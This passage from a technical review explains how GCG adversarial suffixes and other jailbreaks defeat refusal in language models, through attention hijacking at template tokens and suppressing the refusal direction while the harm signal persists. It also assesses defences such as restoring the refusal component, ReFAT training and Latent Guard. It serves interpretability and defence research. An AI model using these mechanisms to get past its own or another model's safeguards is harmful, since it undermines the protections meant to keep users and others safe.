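$$D_G = \frac{c_G \cdot a}{a \cdot a}, \qquad c_G = \sum_{j \in G} c_{j \to i}$$

Suppose, for example, that the string contributes (3, 1), the request contributes (1, −1), and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 0), and its dot product with itself is 16. The string's dot product with the total is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12, so its score is 12/16 = 0.75. The request's dot product with the total is 4, so its score is 4/16 = 0.25.

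The scores of all groups always add up to one because the contributions add up to the total. Vector lengths don't generally add up this way. Here they are about 3.16 and 1.41, which sum to more than the total's length of 4 because the second coordinates cancel. A score can also be below 0 or above 1. If the string contributed (5, 0) and the request (−1, 0), the total would still be (4, 0), but the scores would be 1.25 and −0.25. A negative score means that the group pushed against the combined output.

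The dominance score can separate what the string adds from what the request loses, which activation patching could not do. A string that supplies the new content itself would score high, while one that only absorbed attention would score low despite its high attention weights.

### How GCG strings compare with other suffixes

Ben-Tov and colleagues, who worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, appended six kinds of suffix to 30 requests and computed the dominance score at the template tokens. The suffixes included GCG strings and handcrafted jailbreaks. GCG strings contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the attention output as any other kind.

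GCG strings supply a large part of what attention writes at the template tokens, unusually large even for text that follows a request. This is evidence that they do more than absorb attention. Handcrafted jailbreaks, which people write for the same purpose, score lower. This suggests that strong hijacking is a feature of GCG's strings more than of jailbreaks in general, and that readable jailbreaks depend more on other means, such as the story they tell. Length is unlikely to explain the gap, because readable jailbreaks tend to be longer than a typical GCG string, and a longer text has more tokens competing for attention.

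Under a GCG string, the request's share of the output at the template tokens shrinks from the early layers on, so by the later layers the residual stream at those positions has received relatively little from the request. Later heads can still attend to the request's tokens, but where they attend from a template token depends on the vector at that position, which now consists largely of material from the string. The string's early dominance could therefore make it easier for the string to dominate later layers, although the scores alone are not enough to establish this.

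GCG strings also vary among themselves in how strongly they hijack, and the stronger ones tend to work on more requests.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* found that readable wrappers draw nearly the same attention whether the model complies or refuses. This seems to conflict with the results of Hu and colleagues, who report that attention to the request also falls under AutoDAN and under many-shot jailbreaking, which places a long series of harmful questions and answers before the request. Hu and colleagues started from prompts that worked and replaced between 12.5% and 100% of the surrounding text with a meaningless placeholder. The more of the original text remained, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

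The two results may be compatible, because they come from different comparisons. Hu and colleagues compared meaningful text with placeholders, which presumably attract less attention from most heads than meaningful text does, whatever its purpose. The other paper compared wrappers that worked with wrappers that failed, all of them meaningful. If any coherent text draws attention away from the request, both findings follow, and the amount of attention does little to predict which readable jailbreaks will succeed. The evidence for a link between attention and success is better for GCG strings, partly because researchers have intervened on the contributions directly.

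### Weakening the largest contributions

If hijacking makes the strings work, reducing it should bring refusals back. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by scaling down the top 1% of attention contributions while the model processed the prompt. Attack success fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models they tested. Scores on tests of the models' general usefulness fell by about 2 percentage points or less.

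Scaling down the string's contribution happens after the head has computed its attention weights, so unlike attention knockout, it doesn't shift attention onto the request. Within that layer, the request contributes as much as before, and only the string's contribution shrinks. In the two-coordinate example, reducing the string's (3, 1) to a tenth gives (0.3, 0.1), while the request's contribution stays at (1, −1). The total becomes (1.3, −0.9), and the request's share rises from 0.25 to 0.88. Later layers compute attention from the altered activations, so some attention may still move back to the request there.

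Scaling down these few contributions reduced usefulness only slightly, which suggests that ordinary answers do not depend heavily on them and that attack success did not fall merely because the model was damaged. However, general usefulness tests might not catch a rise in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which would be the most natural side effect of making a model more sensitive to the request.

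Between 9% and 24% of attacks still succeeded. Some strings may spread their influence over many moderate contributions, which a cut-off at the top 1% would miss. Others may depend more on the direct route from the string to the reply tokens. The test also doesn't show what the large contributions contain. They might carry a specific signal to comply, or just enough unrelated material to drown out the request, and removing them would restore refusal in either case.

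### Other attempts to restore attention

Hu and colleagues tried to reverse the shift by changing how every head distributes its attention over the prompt. Their method, attention sharpening, divides the attention scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. This makes large weights larger and small ones smaller, while the total attention to the prompt stays the same. They tested it on jailbreak prompts made with GCG and three other methods, all of which had worked without sharpening. Success fell from 100% to 75% on Mistral-7B, 53% on Qwen2.5-7B, 47% on Llama-3.1-8B and 28% on Gemma-2-9B. The models' average win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions dropped from 83.2% to 80.7%.

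Sharpening is an ambiguous test of the mechanism because it shifts weight towards whichever single tokens already have the most. At $T$ = 0.5, it squares every weight and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose one request token has a weight of 0.3 and seven string tokens have 0.1 each. After sharpening, the request token has 0.56, more than the string tokens combined. If a single string token holds the whole 0.7 instead, the request token drops to 0.16.

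Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could fail with either more attention on the request or even less. The model may refuse in the first case and, in the second, write something harmless that doesn't address the request, as probably happened with some of the AutoDAN replies on Llama-2. Sorting the failed attacks into refusals and off-topic replies would separate the two cases, but an attack success rate counts both as failures.

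Hu and colleagues also examined two existing defences that alter the prompt. SmoothLLM perturbs it at random, and Token Highlighter weakens selected tokens. As they increased the strength of either defence, GCG attacks succeeded less often and attention to the request recovered. But random changes to a GCG string probably disrupt all of its effects, so attention might recover alongside refusal without causing the refusal.

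In a more targeted intervention, *Seeing No Evil* (2026) added 2.0 to the attention scores of the system prompt's tokens in Qwen-VL, a model that accepts images. The success rate of the same adversarial images fell from 88% to 26%. Adding 2.0 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before rescaling, so a system prompt with 0.10 of a head's attention would end up with 0.45. The paper concludes that suppressed attention was causally necessary for the attacks. That is a little too strong, because a boost of this size could lift attention to the system prompt well above its normal level, and extra emphasis on safety instructions might stop an attack that had worked by some other means. Restoring attention exactly to its value in the run without an attack would be a cleaner test.

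Reduced attention also does not always lead to compliance. *Attention Is Where You Attack* tested adversarial tokens that reduce attention to the system prompt's safety instructions rather than to the request. It reports that on Gemma-2-9B, the tokens cut attention to those instructions by an average of 46% in the three targeted layers, but the attack succeeded on only 2 of 200 requests. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 60 of 200, all with cuts of more than 55%. The attack's success rate on Gemma stayed near zero even for prompts with cuts that large.

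One possible reason is that the 20 Gemma heads that attend most to the safety instructions are spread over 14 layers, so most of them were outside the three targeted layers. In Llama-3-8B, 9 of the top 20 are in the first layer. This contrast suggests that a hijack has to reach enough of the relevant heads, and that the average amount of displaced attention is a poor indicator of whether it has. The three models in the study differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

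### What a share of the output leaves out

The dominance score measures the size of a contribution, not its content. In the earlier example, the string contributed (3, 1) and the request (1, −1), which gave scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the refusal direction is (0, −1). The request then adds 1 to the refusal signal and the string subtracts 1, which cancels it. The scores don't reflect this cancellation because the cancelled part does not appear in the total. They would be the same if the string had contributed (3, 0) and the request (1, 0), in which case neither would have affected refusal.

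Arditi and colleagues' projection has the opposite strengths. It measures content, because it counts only what a head adds along the refusal direction, but it covers only eight heads and leaves out what they add in other directions. A string can have a large share whether it actively counteracts refusal or simply crowds out the request, and only measurements along specific directions can distinguish the two.

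The score also assigns each contribution to the position it came from, which is not always where the information began. The string comes after the request, so its tokens can attend to the request and take up information from it. When a template token then attends to the string, the score counts that information as part of the string's contribution. Information from the request may therefore still reach the template tokens indirectly, even when the request's own share of the output is small. This might help explain how a model stays on topic after a strong hijack.

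The measure excludes MLP layers. At the template tokens, an MLP can amplify a small contribution or cancel a large one after attention has added it. At the string's own tokens, MLPs help shape the vectors that attention later copies. In the safety classifiers described earlier, the adversarial signal first formed in early MLP layers. Each score also describes only one layer's attention output, and a string that supplies 0.75 of that output has little effect if the output is small compared with what is already in the residual stream.

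Dominance scores can also miss a hijack when the string comes before the request, as in some of the attacks that Eddoubi and colleagues ran. Heads that attend to the request may then copy activations that the string has already altered, and the score would count this as the request's contribution. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend combining attention with other internal measures, such as the refusal direction.

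## How the refusal signal falls and the signal to comply rises

An adversarial suffix can supply most of what attention writes at the template tokens without affecting refusal, if its contribution lies outside the directions that refusal depends on. Arditi and colleagues checked this in the same runs of Qwen 1.8B in which they saw attention move from the request to the suffix. They computed the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction at each layer, at the last token of each prompt. They did the same for 128 harmless instructions that the model answers.

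The similarity was high for the 128 harmful requests on their own, and it stayed high when a random string followed them. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions.

However, cosine similarity can fall either because the part of the activation along the refusal direction shrinks or because the rest of the activation grows. With the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, the activation (4, 7) has a projection of 8 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. The activation (−8.8, 16.6) also has a projection of 8, but its similarity is only 0.43 because it is much longer. To find out which change happened, we need to look at what each part of the model adds along the refusal direction.

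### Tracing the drop to particular heads

Arditi and colleagues' projection of each head's output onto the refusal direction does this. The technique, direct feature attribution, works for MLPs as well. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the refusal signal at the last token splits into one number per component:

$$\hat r \cdot x^{L} = \hat r \cdot x^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h \hat r \cdot a^{\ell,h} + \hat r \cdot m^{\ell}\Big)$$

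Here $x^0$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Suppose two heads contribute 5 and 2 on a harmful request without the string, and an MLP contributes 1, for a total of 8. If adding the string changes these contributions to 1, 0.5 and 1, the total falls to 2.5, and the first head accounts for 4 of the 5.5 points lost.

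In Qwen 1.8B, the top eight heads' contributions dropped, which means the refusal signal itself shrank. Longer activations alone therefore don't explain the fall in similarity.

The attribution is "direct" because it counts only what a component writes along the refusal direction. A head scores zero if it writes nothing along that direction, even if a later MLP turns the information it passes on into a refusal signal. Picking the top heads on plain harmful requests helps find contributions that disappear when the string is added, but it would miss a head that pushes against refusal only when the string is present.

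### The same shift in Llama-3, Mistral and Gemma

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, looked for the drop in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They computed a refusal direction $r$ for each layer from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions, using the last token of the user's turn. They then ran four attacks, one of them GCG, on 400 requests from HarmBench and kept the attacks that worked. For each attack $A$ they computed the average shift it caused:

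$$s_A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} h^{(l)}(A(x)) - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} h^{(l)}(x)$$

The first term is the layer's mean activation on requests with the attack, and the second is its mean activation on the same requests without it. If an attack only lowered the refusal signal, this shift would point exactly opposite to $r$, so its cosine similarity with $-r$ would be 1.

All four attacks moved activations against the refusal direction $r$. For a baseline direction, Yu and colleagues split the harmful and harmless prompts at random into two groups and took the difference between the groups' average activations. In all but the earliest layers, the shifts lined up far better with $-r$ than with this random direction.

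The match is far from perfect, though, and in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B the similarity stays below 0.6 at every layer. The square of a cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the other vector, so at a similarity of 0.5, a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction. Some of the remainder is expected, since adding any text changes the activations. But it could also contain whatever actually makes the model comply, in which case the drop in refusal would be a side effect.

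### Putting the refusal signal back

To test this, Yu and colleagues reran the successful attacks and reset the refusal component of each activation to its average value on the original harmful requests:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h + \bar r$$

The middle term removes whatever component the attack left along the refusal direction, and $\bar r$ adds back the usual one. In the two-coordinate example, the harmful requests had an average projection of 7. Suppose a string leaves the activation at (1, 2), with a projection of 2.2. Removing 2.2$\hat r$ gives (−0.32, 0.24), and adding 7$\hat r$ gives (3.88, 5.84). The projection is back at 7, and the component at right angles to the refusal direction is unchanged.

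Restoring the component eliminated most of the attacks' success, including GCG's, in all three models. Yu and colleagues saw no loss in the quality of the generated text.

This is much better evidence than the similarity. The string's other changes, including the larger part of the shift, were still in place but were not enough to get harmful answers, so GCG strings do not usually make a model comply in spite of a normal refusal signal. The result also complements the earlier experiments, in which removing the direction without any string was enough to make models comply.

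Raising the refusal signal might make a model refuse even if the jailbreak had worked by some other means, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse nearly anything, even a question about yoga. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this objection by restoring the signal only to the level that the same requests normally produce. The test shows that the attack needs the signal to be low, but not whether the string has other effects or which components lower the signal.

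### What a random change would have done

An intervention can also restore refusals just by disrupting the attack. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that, in prefilled attacks, replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average from harmful requests restored refusal in 100% of cases. Using the average from harmless requests did the same at every layer, so the content of the replacement could not have been the reason.

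Adding only a harm direction gave more convincing results. It restored more refusals than random vectors of the same length at right angles to it, and it rarely made the model refuse harmless requests. However, the random vectors still produced a third to a half of the same effect.

Coalson and Hong (2026) got a much clearer result from the same kind of control in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They studied FlipAttack, which reverses the word order of a request and tells the model to decode it, on a version of Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training. The attack lowered activity along the refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded on 82.0% of requests. Restoring the direction cut the success rate to 0.0%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 80.0%.

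For GCG, Yu and colleagues compared restoring the refusal signal only with no intervention. The FlipAttack result makes it likely that most of the drop in GCG's success was specific to the refusal direction, but FlipAttack is a readable instruction, and gibberish strings may be more fragile. A random control on the GCG runs would show how much of the drop was not specific to that direction.

### How much has to be restored

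Yu and colleagues reset one direction throughout the layers. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the fewest changes that would bring back a refusal. Their method, LOCA, compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a large set of more interpretable directions. LOCA estimates which direction, at which token, would most shift the model's prediction for the first word of its reply back towards refusal if restored to its value in the refused run. It restores that value, recomputes the estimates, and repeats until the model refuses.

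On Llama-3.1-8B, this took about six changes on average, while older methods usually failed even after 20. The most important changes were at the tokens of the user's message in earlier layers and almost entirely at punctuation and template tokens in later layers.

The jailbreaks came from a large general benchmark, so the figure of six may not apply to GCG strings. The result for earlier layers may not fully carry over either. An adversarial suffix leaves the request's activations unchanged, so any early repair would have to act on the suffix's tokens. The result for later layers fits what Ben-Tov and colleagues found about the template tokens.

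Two versions of one study disagree on whether it matters more to suppress refusal throughout the model or at a single point. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) favours suppressing it throughout the model, while *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives* favours a single point.

### Training a model to refuse without the signal

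If GCG strings work by lowering the refusal signal, a model that can refuse without that signal should resist them. Yu and colleagues based a training method, ReFAT, on this idea. They fine-tuned each model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests, and on a share of the training passes they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations. On those passes, the model had to learn to refuse without it. Because training changes the model, they recomputed the direction every four steps. They also trained on 5,000 harmless requests with the direction left in place, so that the model would still answer such requests.

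They then ran GCG from scratch against each trained model. The table gives its success rate, averaged over three judge models. Ordinary refusal training used the same data without removing the direction. Continuous adversarial training is an older method that perturbs the input token vectors in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT | Continuous adversarial training |
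|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% | 14.9% |

Training on more examples of refusals barely helped against GCG, so the gain from ReFAT came from removing the refusal direction during training. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed. The table is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the restoration test, though, because continuous adversarial training doesn't target the refusal direction and still protected the models about as well, and slightly better on Llama-3-8B. The protection may come from training the models to refuse under many kinds of disturbance.

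Many of the GCG attacks that still worked on the retrained Llama-3-8B pushed the model into a different kind of language. In one example it answered in Italian, and in another in loose, slangy English. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest that the model was less sensitive to harm in language unlike those. When a model depends less on a single direction, GCG's search evidently finds strings that work in other ways.

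### A model with several refusal directions

Coalson and Hong extended the same idea with a method that finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, then fine-tunes the model to refuse with that direction removed. The method then finds another such direction, removes both, and trains the model again, for ten rounds in all.

Before this training, the models behaved as Arditi and colleagues' account would predict. Six attacks, including GCG, generally lowered activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. After the training, five of the ten directions in Llama-3-8B were active on harmful requests, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless requests. GCG lowered activity along these five by only 10 to 15%.

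GCG succeeded on just 1.0% of requests in the retrained model, down from 17.5% before retraining, so the measurement describes attacks that almost all failed. A 15% cut takes a similarity of 0.075 to about 0.064, which is still twice the level for harmless requests. The result would contradict the drop to harmless levels in Qwen 1.8B only if a string succeeded while the signal stayed this high.

In the same model, two other attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, use a second model to keep rewriting the request. They lowered the signal along the first two directions by 53 to 58% and along the other three by 25 to 45%, but succeeded on only 0.0% and 1.5% of requests, respectively. Even with all ten directions removed, the model answered only 1% of harmful requests, whereas removing a single direction from the original Llama-3-8B made it answer 92.0%. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds of training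 taught the model to refuse through nonlinear operations, which no single direction captures. The size of the drop therefore helps predict an attack's success only in models where refusal depends on the direction being measured.

The retrained Llama-3-8B's refusal directions could withstand an attack on the prompt, but not a prefilled agreement. When Coalson and Hong started the model's reply with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreement, it gave harmful answers to between 83.5% and 87.5% of requests. This suggests that a push towards agreement can affect whether a model complies, separately from the loss of the refusal signal.

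### A rising signal to comply

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, measured that push. They looked for the components behind the words that open a reply, in five models from the Llama and Vicuna families. Each component gets a score for how much it favours a refusal word over an agreement word:

$$s_c = F_c \cdot u_{\text{refuse}} - F_c \cdot u_{\text{agree}}$$

Here $F_c$ is the component's output, and each $u$ is the vector the model uses to score a word as the next token. For Llama-2-7B, the two words were "Sorry" and "Sure". If a head's output has a dot product of 3 with the vector for "Sorry" and 1 with the vector for "Sure", the head's score is 2.

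In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement on harmless ones. He et al. then scaled each head's activity so that 1 is the refusal head's usual level on harmful requests and the agreement head's usual level on harmless ones.

| Model | Agreement head, harmful request alone | Agreement head, with GCG | Refusal head, with GCG | Refusal head, harmless request |
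|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.34 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Vicuna-13B | −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

On Llama-2-7B, GCG left the refusal head at 0.9997 of its normal activity and raised the agreement head from −0.02 to 0.98, nearly its full level for a harmless request. The other models show the same pattern in milder form, in that the refusal head never moved much more than a third of the way to its harmless level, while the agreement head always moved at least half of the way. The paper's text states that every attack suppresses the refusal heads, but its measurements, which are better evidence, show almost no suppression for GCG on Llama-2-7B.

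Individual prompts show a similar competition between agreement and refusal. When He and colleagues converted activations from the later layers of Llama-2-7B into the words they made most likely, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both in the top five for one GCG prompt. Words of agreement ranked clearly above words of refusal only in the last few layers.

Other attacks on Llama-2-7B changed the signals from the two heads in different proportions. GPTFuzz, which evolves readable role-play templates, lowered the refusal head's signal to 0.28 but raised the agreement head's only to 0.07. DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested layers of fiction, lowered the refusal signal to 0.10 and raised the agreement signal to 1.00. GPTFuzz and GCG had similar success rates on this model, 26% and 24%. The two signals can evidently change independently, and harmful answers can accompany either change.

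He and colleagues did not switch off the agreement head to see whether the attacks would fail, so these observations don't show that the attacks depend on it. The closest test is the earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B, where zeroing three continuation heads only modestly reduced the success of a different jailbreak. GCG's low success rate raises another doubt. If the averages include failed attempts, we would expect the refusal head to be at full strength. But then it would be odd for the agreement head to reach 0.98, unless it responds to the string whether or not the attack works.

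### Whether the results conflict

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues measured the total of every component's contribution along one direction, whereas the JailbreakScope figures cover two heads and a choice between two words. The total can fall while the refusal head's output stays the same. Suppose the refusal head adds (3, 4), which contributes 5 along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). If the string makes the agreement head add (−2.4, −3.2), that contributes −4, and the total drops from 5 to 1.

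This would require agreement and refusal to lie at opposite ends of roughly the same direction, and some evidence suggests they do. He et al. trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts in Llama-2-7B, then looked up which words each classifier's direction favoured. In two of the three types of classifier, one end of the direction favoured words such as "Sure" and the other favoured "cannot" and "Sorry". If GCG lowers the total by adding agreement, restoring the refusal component would cancel that addition too, so the test by Yu et al. would succeed whether the string had suppressed the refusal heads or offset their output.

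The MLPs may also contribute. In Llama-2-7B, the layer 22 MLP affects the choice between the two words more than any other MLP, and GCG moved it away from refusal.

In Qwen 1.8B, the eight refusal heads' own contributions fell sharply, which is harder to reconcile with the result for the head in Llama-2-7B. Both findings could be right, since the models differ in size and safety training, and the Qwen result comes from a single string. It's also possible that weaker refusal heads in Llama-2-7B lost their signal while the strongest one kept it.

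The model reads the request before the string, so the string can't change the activations at the request's tokens. This could explain how a head remains unaffected by the string. A late head that still attends to the request will receive the same evidence of harm and promote "Sorry" as usual, while a head whose attention moves to the string won't. If this is right, the layer-21 head in Llama-2-7B should keep most of its attention on the request under a GCG string, unlike the eight heads in Qwen. Checking that head's attention, and running direct feature attribution on all the other heads with successful and failed strings counted separately, would show whether GCG suppresses the refusal signal in this model or outweighs it.

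## Whether the model still registers the request as harmful

The refusal signal could fall because the string makes the request look harmless to the model, or the model might still register the harm but fail to refuse. *Deception and jailbreak sequence*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, contrasts a change in the model's "perception" with a trigger for its "action". This distinction matters for defence because a monitor that reads the harm signal could detect attacks that get past refusal, provided the attacks leave that signal intact.

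A model registers harm, in the sense used here, if its activations at some position differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests. It can do this without any awareness, and even without using the difference.

### What a string at the end cannot change

One-way attention rules out the most literal version of the first hypothesis. The string doesn't change the activations at the request's own tokens, so whatever marks the request as harmful there remains at full strength during a successful attack. The only exception is at the boundary, where the tokenizer may merge the request's last characters with the string's first.

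It is still unclear what information from the request's tokens reaches later positions. The tokens of the adversarial string, the template and the reply can all attend to the request, but an attention head may attend to it weakly, or copy its topic without the information that it is harmful. So either the harm signal doesn't reach the template tokens, which strong attention hijacking might cause, or it reaches them and something else prevents a refusal.

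Unlike adversarial suffixes, most other jailbreaks can change the activations at the request's own tokens. A role-play placed before the request can change them at every token, and rewording the request changes the tokens themselves. Such attacks could make a request look harmless at its own tokens, so evidence about them carries over poorly to adversarial suffixes.

### An early disagreement

*Representation Engineering* (2023) looked for directions in a model's activations that track concepts such as honesty and harmlessness. It found that Vicuna's activations still separated harmful from harmless requests under two kinds of jailbreak, and that adversarial suffixes had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Kumar and Ahuja cite it as finding that in 90% of successful jailbreaks, the model represented the request as harmful and answered anyway. A year later, Arditi and colleagues found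 that adversarial suffixes reduced activation along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B to about the level of harmless requests, and they noted the contrast with the earlier result.

The studies used different models and reported different quantities, and Arditi and colleagues tested only one string. A figure like 90% is the share of requests classified correctly, which only requires harmful and harmless activations to fall on opposite sides of a threshold. In the earlier two-coordinate example, harmful requests had an average projection of 7 and harmless ones 2, so a threshold halfway between them would be 4.5. A string that lowered every harmful request from 7 to 5 would remove 40% of the gap without causing any classification errors. But the difference in measures can't fully explain the different results, because a drop to the harmless level, as in Qwen 1.8B, would cause errors.

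The remaining difference between the studies is how they chose their directions. Both compared harmful with harmless prompts, but Arditi and colleagues took candidate directions from the template tokens and kept the one with the most control over refusal. That direction could track the model's decision to refuse more closely than the harmfulness of the request. If so, both results could be right, because the suffix could remove the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal intact.

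*Representation Engineering* also reports that amplifying the harmfulness signal made the model refuse more often, even under jailbreaks. The signal can evidently still lead to refusal during an attack. However, the amplified signal may be stronger than the one a plain harmful request would produce, so the result doesn't show whether the attack had weakened the original signal.

### Two signals at two positions

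In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether harm and refusal are separate signals. They started from the observation that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the user's text are missing. The instruction is the same in both cases, so something that affects refusal must happen at the template tokens.

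They compared activations at the last token of the user's text with activations at the last template token, in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models. Harm and refusal normally go together, so they added the two kinds of instruction for which they come apart, which are harmful instructions that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. None of these instructions contained a jailbreak. For each activation $h$, one of their measures was

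$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the centre of a group of ordinary instructions. As a made-up example, let the two centres be (4, 3) and (0, 5). An activation of (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the first and 0.80 with the second, so its score is 0.16 and it counts as closer to the refused harmful group.

At the last token of the user's text, the activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to the harmful group, and those for harmless instructions that it refused were closer to the harmless group. At the last template token, this pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model went on to accept or refuse. Among the nearby positions that Zhao and colleagues checked, only at the last token of the user's text did the activations correctly reflect harmfulness in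 every model.

The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the grouping at the template tokens. The model might have misjudged the harm in exactly those instructions that it wrongly accepted or refused, in which case a signal that encoded only the model's judgment of harm would produce the same pattern. They used interventions to distinguish between the explanations.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the end of the user's text. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are nearly at right angles. Yet adding either one to a harmless instruction makes the model refuse, so refusal alone can't show that the two directions represent different things.

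### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which registering harm and producing a refusal lead to opposite answers. They put the instruction inside a question, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful instruction now calls for a word of agreement, and a harmless one for a word of refusal. The slides from Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

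| Instruction in the question | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

In the first row, the harmfulness direction made the model answer with a word of agreement. If the direction only made refusal words more likely, the answer would have stayed "No".

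The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model would also have kept answering "No" if the refusal direction had no effect. The fourth row rules that out, since there the refusal direction changed the answer to one meaning that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" even more likely.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so a direction that only produces "No" may not control refusal at all. The authors replied that "refusal" describes the direction's effect, which may be as shallow as making the model output words that mean refusal in the context. They expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No" if the prompt did not dictate the two possible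 answers.

As the reader also said, the objection casts more doubt on the name "refusal direction" than on the separation of the two directions. The reply fits the JailbreakScope finding that some directions separating harmful from harmless prompts in Llama-2-7B decode to words such as "Sure" and "cannot". It also changes how to interpret the fall in Qwen 1.8B. If the refusal direction mostly promotes refusal words, its fall is evidence that the model was no longer about to refuse, but it is little evidence of whether the model had registered the harm.

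When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. Training can therefore stop a model from refusing a request that it still registers as harmful, which makes it more plausible that an adversarial string could do the same.

### Where the user's text ends when a string follows it

Zhao and colleagues also scored jailbreak prompts that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompting templates. The refusal score was negative overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some prompts. They concluded that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while the model still registers the request as harmful.

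They then built a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies prompts by their harmfulness score. Its accuracy across jailbreak methods was comparable to or better than that of Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Of the persuasion prompts given to Qwen2, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

For adversarial suffixes, the meaning of the score depends on where it is measured. The score is taken at the last token of the user's instruction, just before the template tokens. Taken literally, this is the last token of the string when one is appended, and a high score there would mean that the harm signal had passed from the request into the string. If the score instead came from the last token of the original request, it would be the same as without an attack, because the string comes later and can't change it. A detector reading that position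 would catch suffix attacks as reliably as plain requests, but its success would not help explain how the attack works.

On the literal reading, the last token of a GCG string might resemble neither group, because Zhao and colleagues took their group centres from ordinary instructions, which end in a word or punctuation mark that belongs to the sentence. If the token's similarity were 0.11 to the harmful centre and 0.10 to the harmless one, its score would be 0.01, and a detector with its threshold at zero would classify it as harmful on almost no evidence. Gibberish might also raise the score whatever the request. Scoring the same string after harmless requests would show whether it does.

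The clustering result shows that the last token of a plain harmful request carries a signal of harm in these models, so an adversarial suffix never removes that signal from the prompt as a whole.

### When a harmfulness vector measures refusal

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about jailbreaks in general. They tested 24 types of jailbreak on Vicuna-13B, using 352 harmful prompts. To find a harmfulness vector, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then averaged the differences in activation between the two versions. This controls for wording better than comparing two unrelated sets of prompts.

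Harmful questions alone had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the harmfulness vector. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered this similarity substantially, which Ball and colleagues took as evidence that these jailbreaks suppress the model's perception of harm. However, asking for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic worked on 67% of prompts, although the similarity stayed fairly high. Removing the vowels from the request made the similarity negative but worked on less than 20% of prompts, possibly because the model often couldn't understand the text.

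However, Ball and colleagues appear to have measured the signal at a template token. They computed the vector at the "last instruction token", but their list of end-of-instruction tokens includes the "Assistant:" that opens the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template group by whether the model refuses. The suppressed harmfulness that Ball and colleagues reported may therefore be the same fall in the refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues observed. Ball and colleagues also noted that their vector was closely related to the one that controls refusal.

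The study's 24 jailbreak types include one universal string from the GCG paper, but it worked on fewer than 20% of prompts. An average over its activations would mostly reflect failed attacks, so the study offers little evidence about how a working string affects the harm signal.

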